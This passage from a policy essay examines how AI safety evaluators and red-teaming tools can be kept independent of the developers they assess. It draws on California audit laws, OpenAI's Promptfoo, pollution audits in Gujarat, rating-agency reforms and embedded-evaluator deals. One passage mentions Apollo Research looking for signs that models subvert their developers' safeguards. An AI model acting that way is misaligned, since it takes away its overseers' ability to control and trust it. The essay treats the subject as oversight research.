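The White House accord is less clear. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He may have been loosely describing peer pressure. But if one signatory audited another, the dispute would be over the meaning of "independent", which is one of the terms Desai found undefined.

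The last case is an independent auditor that uses a developer-owned tool. Whether the auditor is still independent depends on whose system it is auditing. Suppose it uses Promptfoo's hosted service to assess OpenAI. Under SB 813, an IVO should have no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses or that company's affiliates. An auditor that cannot write its attacks or grade the answers without OpenAI's servers arguably depends on OpenAI in this way. The argument is weaker if the auditor runs the open-source code on its own machines with another company's grader model.

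But if the auditor uses the same service to assess the bank, the company under assessment is the bank, and OpenAI is not its affiliate. The auditor did not build the agent, owns no share in the bank and has no reason to please it beyond the fee. It could pass every independence test in both laws even though its tool belongs to OpenAI, which supplies the agent's model.

### The missing rule for tool owners

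California's laws regulate auditors but barely regulate the companies that own the tools auditors use. An IVO applicant must list the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it plans to use and report any later changes. An applicant that uses Promptfoo would therefore have to tell the agency, but the text does not require it to disclose that OpenAI owns Promptfoo or to explain what else OpenAI sells.

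AB 1405 covers anyone who would "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered audit. Selling software is not normally selling an audit, so a tool's owner would not usually count as an auditor. This is less clear when the owner sells a hosted service that writes the attacks, grades the answers and produces a compliance report with little help from the user. Even then, a court would probably see the customer as the one doing the audit, because the customer decides what to test and draws the conclusions.

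Lawmakers had some reason to focus on auditors. An auditor signs the report and can lose its registration, so it has a motive to choose tools carefully. It must also explain the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods, and tell the client about material gaps in the evidence or access it had. An auditor that could not inspect how a hosted service generates its attacks might have to disclose that. These duties are less effective when tests are missing, because an auditor may never notice the omission.

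The committee's own analysis includes an example of a conflict of interest built into a tool. In the 1960s American Airlines began using a computer program to book flights, and in the 1980s it offered the program to other airlines. An audit found that American's flights appeared at the top of the search results even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told a congressional investigation that this preference was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system". Regulators eventually made rules against the bias. Rules for travel agents alone would not have addressed it, because the agents who used the program had no stake in its ranking.

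California's agency could close much of the gap without a new law. SB 813 lists only the minimum the agency must consider when it designates an IVO, so the agency could also ask who owns the applicant's tools. AB 1405 allows it to adopt further independence standards for registered auditors. But licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules count as meeting all of AB 1405's independence standards, apparently including any the agency adds later. If so, an accounting firm could ignore a new rule about tool ownership unless it also wanted to become an IVO.

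## Safeguards on who chooses and pays the evaluator

Under every AI law and accord described so far, the company being assessed chooses its assessor. California bars fees that depend on the result, but an assessor there can still lose next year's work by giving a client a failing assessment. The best evidence on what happens when clients can't choose their auditors comes from pollution audits in India.

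### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years.

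The old system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could decertify an auditor for a false report, and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the average price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

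The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other 233, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Their staff visited unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

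The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false passes by about 80% but did not end them. Under it, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

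Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new system. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. This is encouraging for AI, where experienced evaluators are few and a reform would have to work with the existing ones.

The plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up their waste water. A few extreme plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the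 limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts of the new system separately, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant, and if back-checks were the only change, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get rehired.

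Two findings give some indication of the separate effects. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the new system when the accuracy bonus began, although something else may have changed at the same time. Audit firms also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a surprise back-check there. But supporters of a law that copied only one part of the new system could not cite the experiment as evidence that it would work.

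Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Software now assigns auditors at random, and the plants again pay for their own audits, but at a fixed amount. The experiment doesn't show whether this works as well as paying auditors from a central pool.

The old system closely resembles a developer hiring an outside evaluator, but AI safety is harder to measure than smoke. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the bank's agent "agreed with" a customer's risky investment plan, and one of them would then lose a bonus for matching the back-check. The bonus would work better for questions with clear answers, such as whether the agent revealed a planted account balance.

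### Assignment by a public board

In May 2010 the US Senate passed Senator Al Franken's amendment, a plan to assign rating agencies to mortgage securities and other complex bonds. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) reprints the text. An issuer seeking a first rating would have applied to a new board, which would have picked the agency by lottery, rotation or another published method. The plan barred the board from considering which agency the issuer preferred, but allowed it to give more work to agencies with good records. The issuer would still have paid the agency a reasonable fee.

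The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC's report of December 2012 discussed three options: an assignment system, new ways of paying agencies, and changes to an existing programme that encourages agencies to publish ratings no issuer ordered. The report recommended a public discussion, and the SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* in May 2013. The SEC decided not to write a rule on assignment.

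The plan's main weakness was that issuers could still buy extra ratings. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024) reports that SEC staff thought random assignment might reduce the conflict of interest, but might also fail because issuers could keep shopping for extra ratings. In the earlier best-of-five example, an AI system that should fail has a 16% chance of passing a single test, but a 58% chance of passing if its owner can add four more tests and advertise the best score.

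The amendment would have required issuers to disclose whether a rating came from an assigned agency. This disclosure is useful if readers can also see the assigned agency's rating, which issuers can't inflate by getting additional ratings.

The Structured Finance Association (2021), a trade body for the industry that bundles and sells loans, strongly opposes assignment. It argues that a board would replace one conflict of interest with another, harm competition and service, and substitute its own judgment for that of many different investors. Its members include issuers, who would lose their choice of agency. But its point about a new conflict is a good one, because the Franken plan gave investors' representatives most of the seats on the board, and investors who already own a bond may dislike a harsh rating as much as its issuer does.

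An SEC advisory group suggested a milder reform in 2020, in which issuers would choose the rating agency and bondholders would ratify the choice. An AI developer's large business customers could probably ratify its choice of auditor in the same way. A vote by a bank's depositors on who tests the bank's chatbot seems much less feasible.

Having a board assign the work would remove the strongest pressure on a hired AI evaluator. In the earlier example, half of clients left after a fail, so each fail cost the evaluator 4.5 fees in future work. Under assignment, a fail would cost it nothing. The practical difficulty is finding enough evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations dedicated to testing the safety of frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. These organisations also specialise, for example in deception or biological risks,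 so a lottery for some tests might have only one or two qualified entrants.

### Compulsory rotation

Rotation lets the client choose an evaluator but limits how long it can keep the same one. If a client could stay forever, its later fees would be worth nine times this year's fee, at the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier. With a four-year limit, they would be worth 2.4 times this year's fee in the first year and nothing in the fourth. The evaluator's cost of failing that client would fall from 4.5 fees to 1.2 in the first year and to zero in the fourth.

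In 2013, the European Union adopted a rotation rule for rating agencies that covers only re-securitisations, which are bonds made from pieces of earlier bundles of loans. An agency generally can't rate new re-securitisations containing assets from the same source for more than four years, though small agencies are exempt. Banks have created few of these bonds since the financial crisis, so there has been little opportunity to test the rule.

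*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed audit systems in other industries for lessons about AI and found mixed evidence on changing auditors. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. But a study of financial audits found few benefits from changing the partner in charge, apart from more corrections to past accounts in the first two years. A new auditor also has to learn how the client works, which could take a long time at a large AI developer.

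Gujarat's old system suggests that rotation alone is not enough, because false reports were common despite a three-year limit on how long an auditor could keep a client. An auditor who has to leave one client needs to attract another, and a reputation for leniency helps.

The bank could rotate its grading tool more easily than its accountant, by ending one subscription and starting another. The new tool might find faults that the old one missed. The bank would need to run both tools on the same version of its agent at least once to tell whether a change in the score came from the agent or the tool. If a rule required only a change of tool, the bank could choose the most lenient one each time.

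### Payment by the people who rely on the grade

Bond investors want accurate ratings more than issuers do, and a few agencies still charge investors. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, as one would expect if fees influenced its ratings.

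An investor-paid agency may also improve its competitors' ratings. In *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (2014), Xia found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, which charges investors, began to cover the same companies. Becker and Milbourn had found that ratings got worse when Fitch, which charges issuers, gained market share. These results are compatible because issuers could take their business to Fitch, whereas Egan-Jones's ratings let investors check S&P's.

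An old problem with charging investors for ratings is that one subscriber can share them with everyone else. In its 2011 paper, the SEC asked for comments on a system that would charge everyone who used a rating, including the parties to contracts that mentioned one, with auditors checking that they paid. Checking every such contract would take a lot of work. Investors also have interests of their own, since a fund that can't hold low-rated bonds may not want its bonds downgraded.

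Companies often sell grading tools by subscription, as Moody's once sold its manuals to investors. But when the bank subscribes to Promptfoo to test its own agent, it is in the position of a bond issuer, because it is paying to have its own product graded. An evaluator that many deployers paid to test models they were thinking of buying would be closer to an investor-paid agency. Brundage and colleagues mention payments from business customers in high-stakes industries as one possible source of funding. Such an evaluator would have good reason to be accurate about faults that hurt deployers, but less reason to look for faults that mainly hurt other people.

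### Levies and pooled funds

Deployers might also each wait for the others to pay for an evaluation. Suppose a thorough one for a popular model costs $500,000 and is worth $20,000 to each of 100 banks. No bank would order it alone, although together they value it at $2 million. A levy of $5,000 per bank would cover the cost.

Developers could pay a levy instead. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could fund a large expansion of AI auditing. A levy of 0.1% on $100 billion of revenue would raise $100 million a year. For comparison, they put the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding at £66 million.

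Pooling the money also makes evaluators less dependent on any one client. In other professions, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees typically counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. Frontier AI has so few developers that this limit would be hard to meet. An auditor paid equally by the six companies in the White House accord, and by no one else, would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work. A common fund would avoid the problem, as long as a developer could not withhold its contribution after a bad report.

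Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also support an oversight board to set standards and discipline auditors who break them. Part of their evidence comes from vehicle emissions testing, where owners were much less likely to return to a station that had failed their car.

But arrangements like Gujarat's are rare. Raji and colleagues' survey of American audits includes ten third-party schemes, for products as different as toys and medical devices, and none had a regulator choose a private auditor. The company under audit chose and paid a private auditor in six of the schemes, and public inspectors did the audits in the other four.

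A public fund would have its own conflicts of interest. A government may be reluctant to see one of its leading AI companies fail a test, and developers could lobby to keep the levy small. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a single way to pay auditors, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. In December, the six companies in the White House accord were preparing to hire their own auditors.

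A fund that paid for grading tools would also leave the tool owners' other business interests in place. Raji and colleagues review several studies of companies that evaluate customers and also sell them other things. Emissions-testing stations with more to sell were more likely to pass cars that should have failed, and financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services. Another study found no such effect on the quality of expert reports for takeover targets. OpenAI would have a similar incentive even if a public fund bought every Promptfoo subscription.

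### Insurers in place of hired evaluators

Weil wants insurers to replace the verifiers that developers hire. Under his plan, the law would require AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would assess a developer's risks, perhaps with the help of an outside evaluator, and set a premium. It would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the customer if it charged too much. It could also keep monitoring the developer and demand fixes as a condition of cover. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which takes less knowledge of AI than supervising evaluators does.

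Weil's historical model is Underwriters Laboratories, whose forerunner began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. He argues that the laboratory earned its authority while it answered to the insurers. It has kept a good reputation since manufacturers began paying for its tests, perhaps because the insurers had set the standard. But that lasting reputation also suggests that a tester can stay careful after the payer changes, at least when buyers care about their own safety.

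A closer comparison is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate cars, including on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Like many people whom an AI system could harm, pedestrians don't choose the product that might hurt them. The driver's insurer may have to pay for the injury, so it wants accurate ratings. Insurers can check whether the car ratings predict claims because they see a great many car accidents, but they have much less experience of AI accidents.

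Weil replies that insurers have often covered new risks, such as satellite launches and nuclear reactors, without a record of past losses. They could charge a developer more if its systems were hard to assess, which would give it a reason to grant evaluators access. The satellite and reactor examples show that insurers can price an unfamiliar risk, although the price may be wrong.

He concedes that no private insurer could cover the largest losses. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and he thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. Limited cover weakens an insurer's incentive to require precautions. In a hypothetical case, a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but an insurer whose cover stops at $10 billion expects to pay only $10 million. Each year, a precaution that halved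 the risk would be worth $500 million to the public but only $5 million to the insurer, which would not insist on it if it cost $50 million.

For risks like these, Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, and that the government cover some losses beyond that. He expects ordinary insurance to help too, because measures such as better containment reduce both small and large harms. That seems plausible for security failures, but less plausible for dangers that don't cause small accidents first.

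Developers could still shop around for a lenient insurer. Such an insurer would lose money on ordinary claims, while a lenient evaluator mostly doesn't face such losses. But an insurer can price a risk accurately without the product being safe, so it may be willing to cover a dangerous developer that can afford the premium.

Insurance therefore suits the bank better than it suits a frontier developer, because an insurer can easily afford a $40 million claim over leaked balances. If the insurer suspected that OpenAI's tool, Promptfoo, was lenient, it could insist on a test with a second tool before giving the bank a discount for passing.

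### When every evaluator uses the same tool

A reform that makes evaluators independent can still leave them all relying on the same software. If a board assigned the bank one of three evaluators by lottery, and all three used Promptfoo's hosted tests with the default grader, the lottery would make little difference to the grade. A tool that missed 20% of the failures of OpenAI's models and 10% of a rival's, as in the earlier example, would do so whichever evaluator ran it.

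Back-checks with the same tool would not reveal this, and a bonus for accuracy could make it worse. In Gujarat, the auditors and back-checkers used the same technology, which was reasonable because the textile mills hadn't designed it. But if the bank's agent gives 20 harmful answers in 200 and the tool catches 16, an evaluator who trusts the tool reports 16. The back-checker runs the same tool and also gets 16, so the evaluator earns the full bonus. An evaluator who read every answer and reported all 20 would look inaccurate and might lose the bonus.

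The board could also choose the tool. A single official tool would make grades easier to compare, but every bank would miss the same problems, and developers would learn its tests. The tool's owner would also gain something like the regulatory licence that Partnoy described.

Choosing among several tools by lottery would avoid some of these problems and prevent the bank from shopping for a lenient tool, but chance could then decide whether the bank's agent reached 95%. Two of Wan and colleagues' graders passed about 98% and 92% of the same answers.

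Assigning a different tool to the back-checker would probably be better. The bank could still use any tool to find bugs, and the evaluator could keep its usual one. For grades with legal weight, the back-checker would regrade the stored answers with a second tool, and a person would read the answers that the two tools graded differently. This need not take long, since even Wan and colleagues' eight graders disagreed on only about one answer in nine. Both tools would miss some of the same harmful answers, so the person should also check a random sample of the answers on which the tools agreed. The back-checker would have to send some new attacks too, because regrading can't show how the agent would have answered questions that the first tool never sent.

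The second tool should not belong to the company that supplied the agent's model or to one of that company's competitors. If the agent ran on a Google model, for example, assigning Promptfoo would mean using OpenAI's software to grade an agent built on a rival's model.

This rule would exclude most of the popular free tools. The UK government's Inspect and ETH Zurich's AgentDojo would still qualify, though the bank might need someone to add finance tests to them. A levy could pay for that work, and might do more good that way than by paying evaluators' fees, because every evaluator could use the improved tools, including evaluators whose clients still choose them.

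## Safeguards on ownership, disclosure and the tool itself

Barring developers' tools from the back-check is a mild form of separation, the practice of keeping a grader's work apart from business that could distort it. Lawmakers have imposed stricter forms on accountants and rating agencies.

### Separation in accounting and credit ratings

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding much of its debt from investors. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars an accounting firm from selling certain services to a public company it audits, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit and the design of financial information systems. The firm can still sell these services to other companies, and can sell tax advice to an audit client if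 the client's audit committee agrees in advance.

An auditor that designed a client's accounting system would have to criticise its own work to report a fault in that system. It would also have more to lose from an honest report, since an angry client could cancel the consulting as well as the audit. The ban removes much of both problems.

The evidence that these services made audits worse is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies that bought relatively more other services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their profits. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that this result depended on how researchers measured the manipulation. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found no consistent link between companies later having to correct their accounts and the fees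 they had paid their auditors for systems design or internal audit, both of which Congress had banned. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors corrected their accounts less often, perhaps because the tax work taught the auditors something useful. Developers make a similar argument when they say building models helps them test models.

The European Union's 2013 rules bar a rating agency from rating a company if one investor holds at least 10% of both. If one investor holds at least 5% of both, the agency must disclose those holdings. An investor with at least 5% of one agency may not hold 5% or more of another outside the same group, so that competing agencies don't share a large owner.

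Research on Moody's provides some evidence that ownership affects ratings. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), in *Large Shareholders and Credit Ratings*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to companies linked to Moody's two largest shareholders. Those shareholders owned only part of Moody's and did not manage its ratings, whereas OpenAI owns all of Promptfoo.

### A sale, a separate company or a limit on legal use

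A rule like the European one would stop Promptfoo from grading OpenAI's models, since OpenAI owns far more than 10% of both. A rule like Sarbanes-Oxley would make OpenAI choose, for each customer, whether to sell the model or supply the grade the customer shows to a regulator.

The strictest safeguard would be to make OpenAI sell Promptfoo. The new owner would not profit from sales of OpenAI's models, but it might have other interests. For example, a security company that sells protection benefits when customers are worried. OpenAI could also keep some influence as a large customer or as the supplier of the default grader model. And Promptfoo would lose the money and inside knowledge that its founders gave as reasons for selling to OpenAI.

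OpenAI could instead keep Promptfoo as a separate company with its own directors, and bar the staff who train OpenAI's models from seeing Promptfoo's hidden tests. American rating agencies have had a comparable internal rule since the SEC's 2014 reforms. Staff who help decide a rating may not take part in sales or let sales considerations influence them. Such a rule would stop someone selling OpenAI's models from pressuring a Promptfoo engineer. It would do less to restrain OpenAI itself, which would still collect the profits and could replace Promptfoo's manager if the tool's results kept embarrassing the company.

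The lightest option is to limit what the grade can be used for. Anyone could still use Promptfoo to find faults, but its grade would carry no legal weight if OpenAI supplied the model or competed with the company that did. In the earlier example, a pass that served as evidence in court was worth $0.4 million a year to the company that held it. This rule would remove that value from a Promptfoo pass but leave the tool just as useful to the bank's engineers. California's agency could probably adopt the rule for IVOs when it writes their criteria. The rule wouldn't help bank managers who trusted a lenient grade when deciding whether to launch, but they can check the answers themselves.

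This third option seems the best fit for a free tool that many small companies rely on. But it requires a credible alternative for the grades that count, and the owners of AI tools are connected to one another. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its reorganisation in October 2025, so a bank that checked a Promptfoo grade with Microsoft's tool would be comparing tools with linked owners. The EU's 5% rule prevents this kind of link between rating agencies.

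### Publishing grades and sharing the data

In October 2009 the SEC proposed a rule that would have made issuers disclose every preliminary rating, but never adopted it. Sangiorgi and Spatt recommend a similar rule.

Applied literally to AI, the rule would produce a mass of useless numbers, because the bank's engineers may run Promptfoo twenty times a day while they fix the agent. The bank could instead declare official runs before starting them and publish the results of all of them. It could still do practice runs in private, but these would not help it exploit luck if each official run used new tests.

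Disclosure can also give competitors the data to check a grade. In 2009 the SEC amended its Rule 17g-5 for mortgage securities and other complex bonds. A bank that hires an agency to rate such a bond must also post everything it gives the agency to a password-protected website, where other registered agencies can use the data to produce unsolicited ratings. The rule was meant to raise the chance that someone exposes a false rating, which is q in the earlier model.

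Few agencies took up the offer. An unsolicited rating takes skilled work, earns no fee, and may annoy a bank that could become a customer. The rule also required an agency that looked at ten or more securities in a year to rate at least a tenth of them, which was meant to keep out agencies that were only curious.

A version for AI might work better, because regrading stored answers is much cheaper than analysing thousands of mortgages. Some companies would also have a reason to do it for free. Anthropic, for example, would gain from showing that Promptfoo had missed failures by an OpenAI model. The bank would need to remove customers' details first, and someone neutral would have to check the competitor's findings.

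### Making graders liable

For years, American rating agencies defended themselves in court by arguing that ratings were opinions, which the First Amendment protects. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, which made it easier to sue them, an investor has to present facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security properly. In 2012 an Australian court went further and held S&P liable for giving an AAA rating to a complex product on which 13 local councils lost most of the money they invested.

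Dimitrov and colleagues' evidence that corporate ratings got worse after Dodd-Frank was strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share. Moody's and S&P had the most reputation to protect there, so the researchers concluded that the agencies were rating defensively. By contrast, *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2017) found that corporate ratings predicted default better after the crisis, although investors relied on them less. The crisis damaged the agencies' reputations shortly before Congress changed the law, so neither result isolates the effect of liability.

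A simple calculation shows how liability can make a grader too cautious. Suppose an evaluator would lose $2 million in a lawsuit over a false pass, but a needless fail would cost it only $50,000 in lost work. It does better to fail any agent whose chance p of being unsafe satisfies

p × $2,000,000 > (1 − p) × $50,000,

which means any p above about 2.4%. If it saw 100 agents that each had a 3% chance of being unsafe, it would fail all of them to stop three. Liability only for reckless work, as in Dodd-Frank, reduces this problem because an evaluator that did careful work could pass an agent without fearing every accident.

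Liability might also not fall on the tool's owner. Open-source licences such as Promptfoo's normally disclaim responsibility for the software's faults, so an injured customer would sue the bank or its evaluator. The evaluator would then have a reason to check the tool, but OpenAI would have little new reason to improve it.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 several AI developers promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises. More than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. It asks developers to use several independent organisations, give them the same access as senior staff, let them publish their findings and protect them from retaliation.

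The letter recommends a longer standard called AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, says that when applying the standard it sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts money that depends on its results, and discloses in each public report whether it was paid. Developers may point out confidential information for removal but may not hide poor results.

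Soon after the promises, a disagreement arose over publication. Two people who knew about the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish until at least 5 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Both companies feared that trade secrets would reach competitors. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and usually removed only secret details.

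On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors a month later. One of them, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, published unusually detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | The forum's letter | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
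|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | No reward that depends on the findings | METR takes no money from AI companies, but uses their models free | No fee; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
| Ownership | Developers must not own or govern evaluators, or do other significant business with them | Evaluators should not own shares in Anthropic | OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest |
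| Access | The same as senior staff who assess similar risks | Employee-like, for six people | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks |
| Publication | The evaluator has full editorial control | METR publishes, with no Anthropic veto | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | For a limited time, to protect interests such as privacy and security | Anthropic can require it; METR can disclose whether it affected the findings | OpenAI can ask for it, but a board committee gets the full report |

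Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI's arrangements with the other three assessors differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their developers' safeguards. Under an unusual term of that agreement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something,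 Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined. In December, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of a certain kind. Goodfire, the fourth assessor, studies the inner workings of models, and OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its work. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

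METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first large report under its new access to Anthropic, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the redacted material could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

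It helps readers to know that something is missing from such a report, but they still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, much as bond investors had to trust a rating agency. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* offers a partial way around this. It combined findings from several developers, and none of them had the right to approve the industry-level report.

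Anthropic also hired the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator in an issuer-pays arrangement, where the company being evaluated pays the evaluator. Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). By contrast, AVERI, the research institute that Brundage runs, took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

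### How independent are the evaluators?

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still have other ties to it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces the funding of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. He argues that billionaires with investments in AI companies fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies had funded a charity that paid for the inspection of oil companies.

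He expects supporters to reply that some donors have given their shares to charity and that some former employees have sold theirs. He thinks this reply is inadequate, because the public also has to believe the evaluators are independent. He quotes METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

According to its funding page, METR relies on donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so its survival does not depend on any developer's fees. The ban does not cover donors who own shares in a developer but do not work for one, which is Bak-Coleman's main complaint.

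Some people involved in the forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first article by pointing him to AEF-1. He replied with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), a list of what he considers its loopholes. AEF-1 includes a question about whether an evaluator's staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. The question does not cover someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company, and the answer in the report was still "No". METR had disclosed the talks, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them.

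AEF-1 could easily close this gap by adding a sentence that asks about recent jobs and pending offers. *PNAS*, a scientific journal, asks authors about interests from the previous four years. According to OpenAI's announcement, its pilot already has rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods.

AEF-1 also bars the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

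His objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the developer to invite it back. Transluce expects to do a larger assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, though the details aren't settled, and a harsh report in January could put that work at risk. In its letter, the forum asks developers not to retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings, but a developer that doesn't renew access can always give another reason. A multi-year contract or a law guaranteeing access would reduce the problem. So would working with several developers, as METR does. One idea in the talks that Reuters described would make the problem worse by banning evaluators from working at two developers at once.

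Personal ties raise similar questions. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that the husband of a lead outside investigator of the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also say that the field has always been small and that people from leading laboratories are well suited to the work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects these defenses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

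Applying accountancy's strict rules would probably exclude many of the few hundred people who can do this work. Requiring evaluators to disclose every tie, and barring the closest ones, seems more workable for now. A remote connection through a donor's investments is still a conflict of interest by the usual definition, but it gives an evaluator much less reason to favor a model than owning the company that sells it.

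### Hidden tests and a second grader

None of the letter's five conditions concerns who owns the software that evaluators use, so someone also has to check the software itself. There is little official guidance on this. The July guide to automated evaluation from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies, does not cover red-teaming or how to interpret results.

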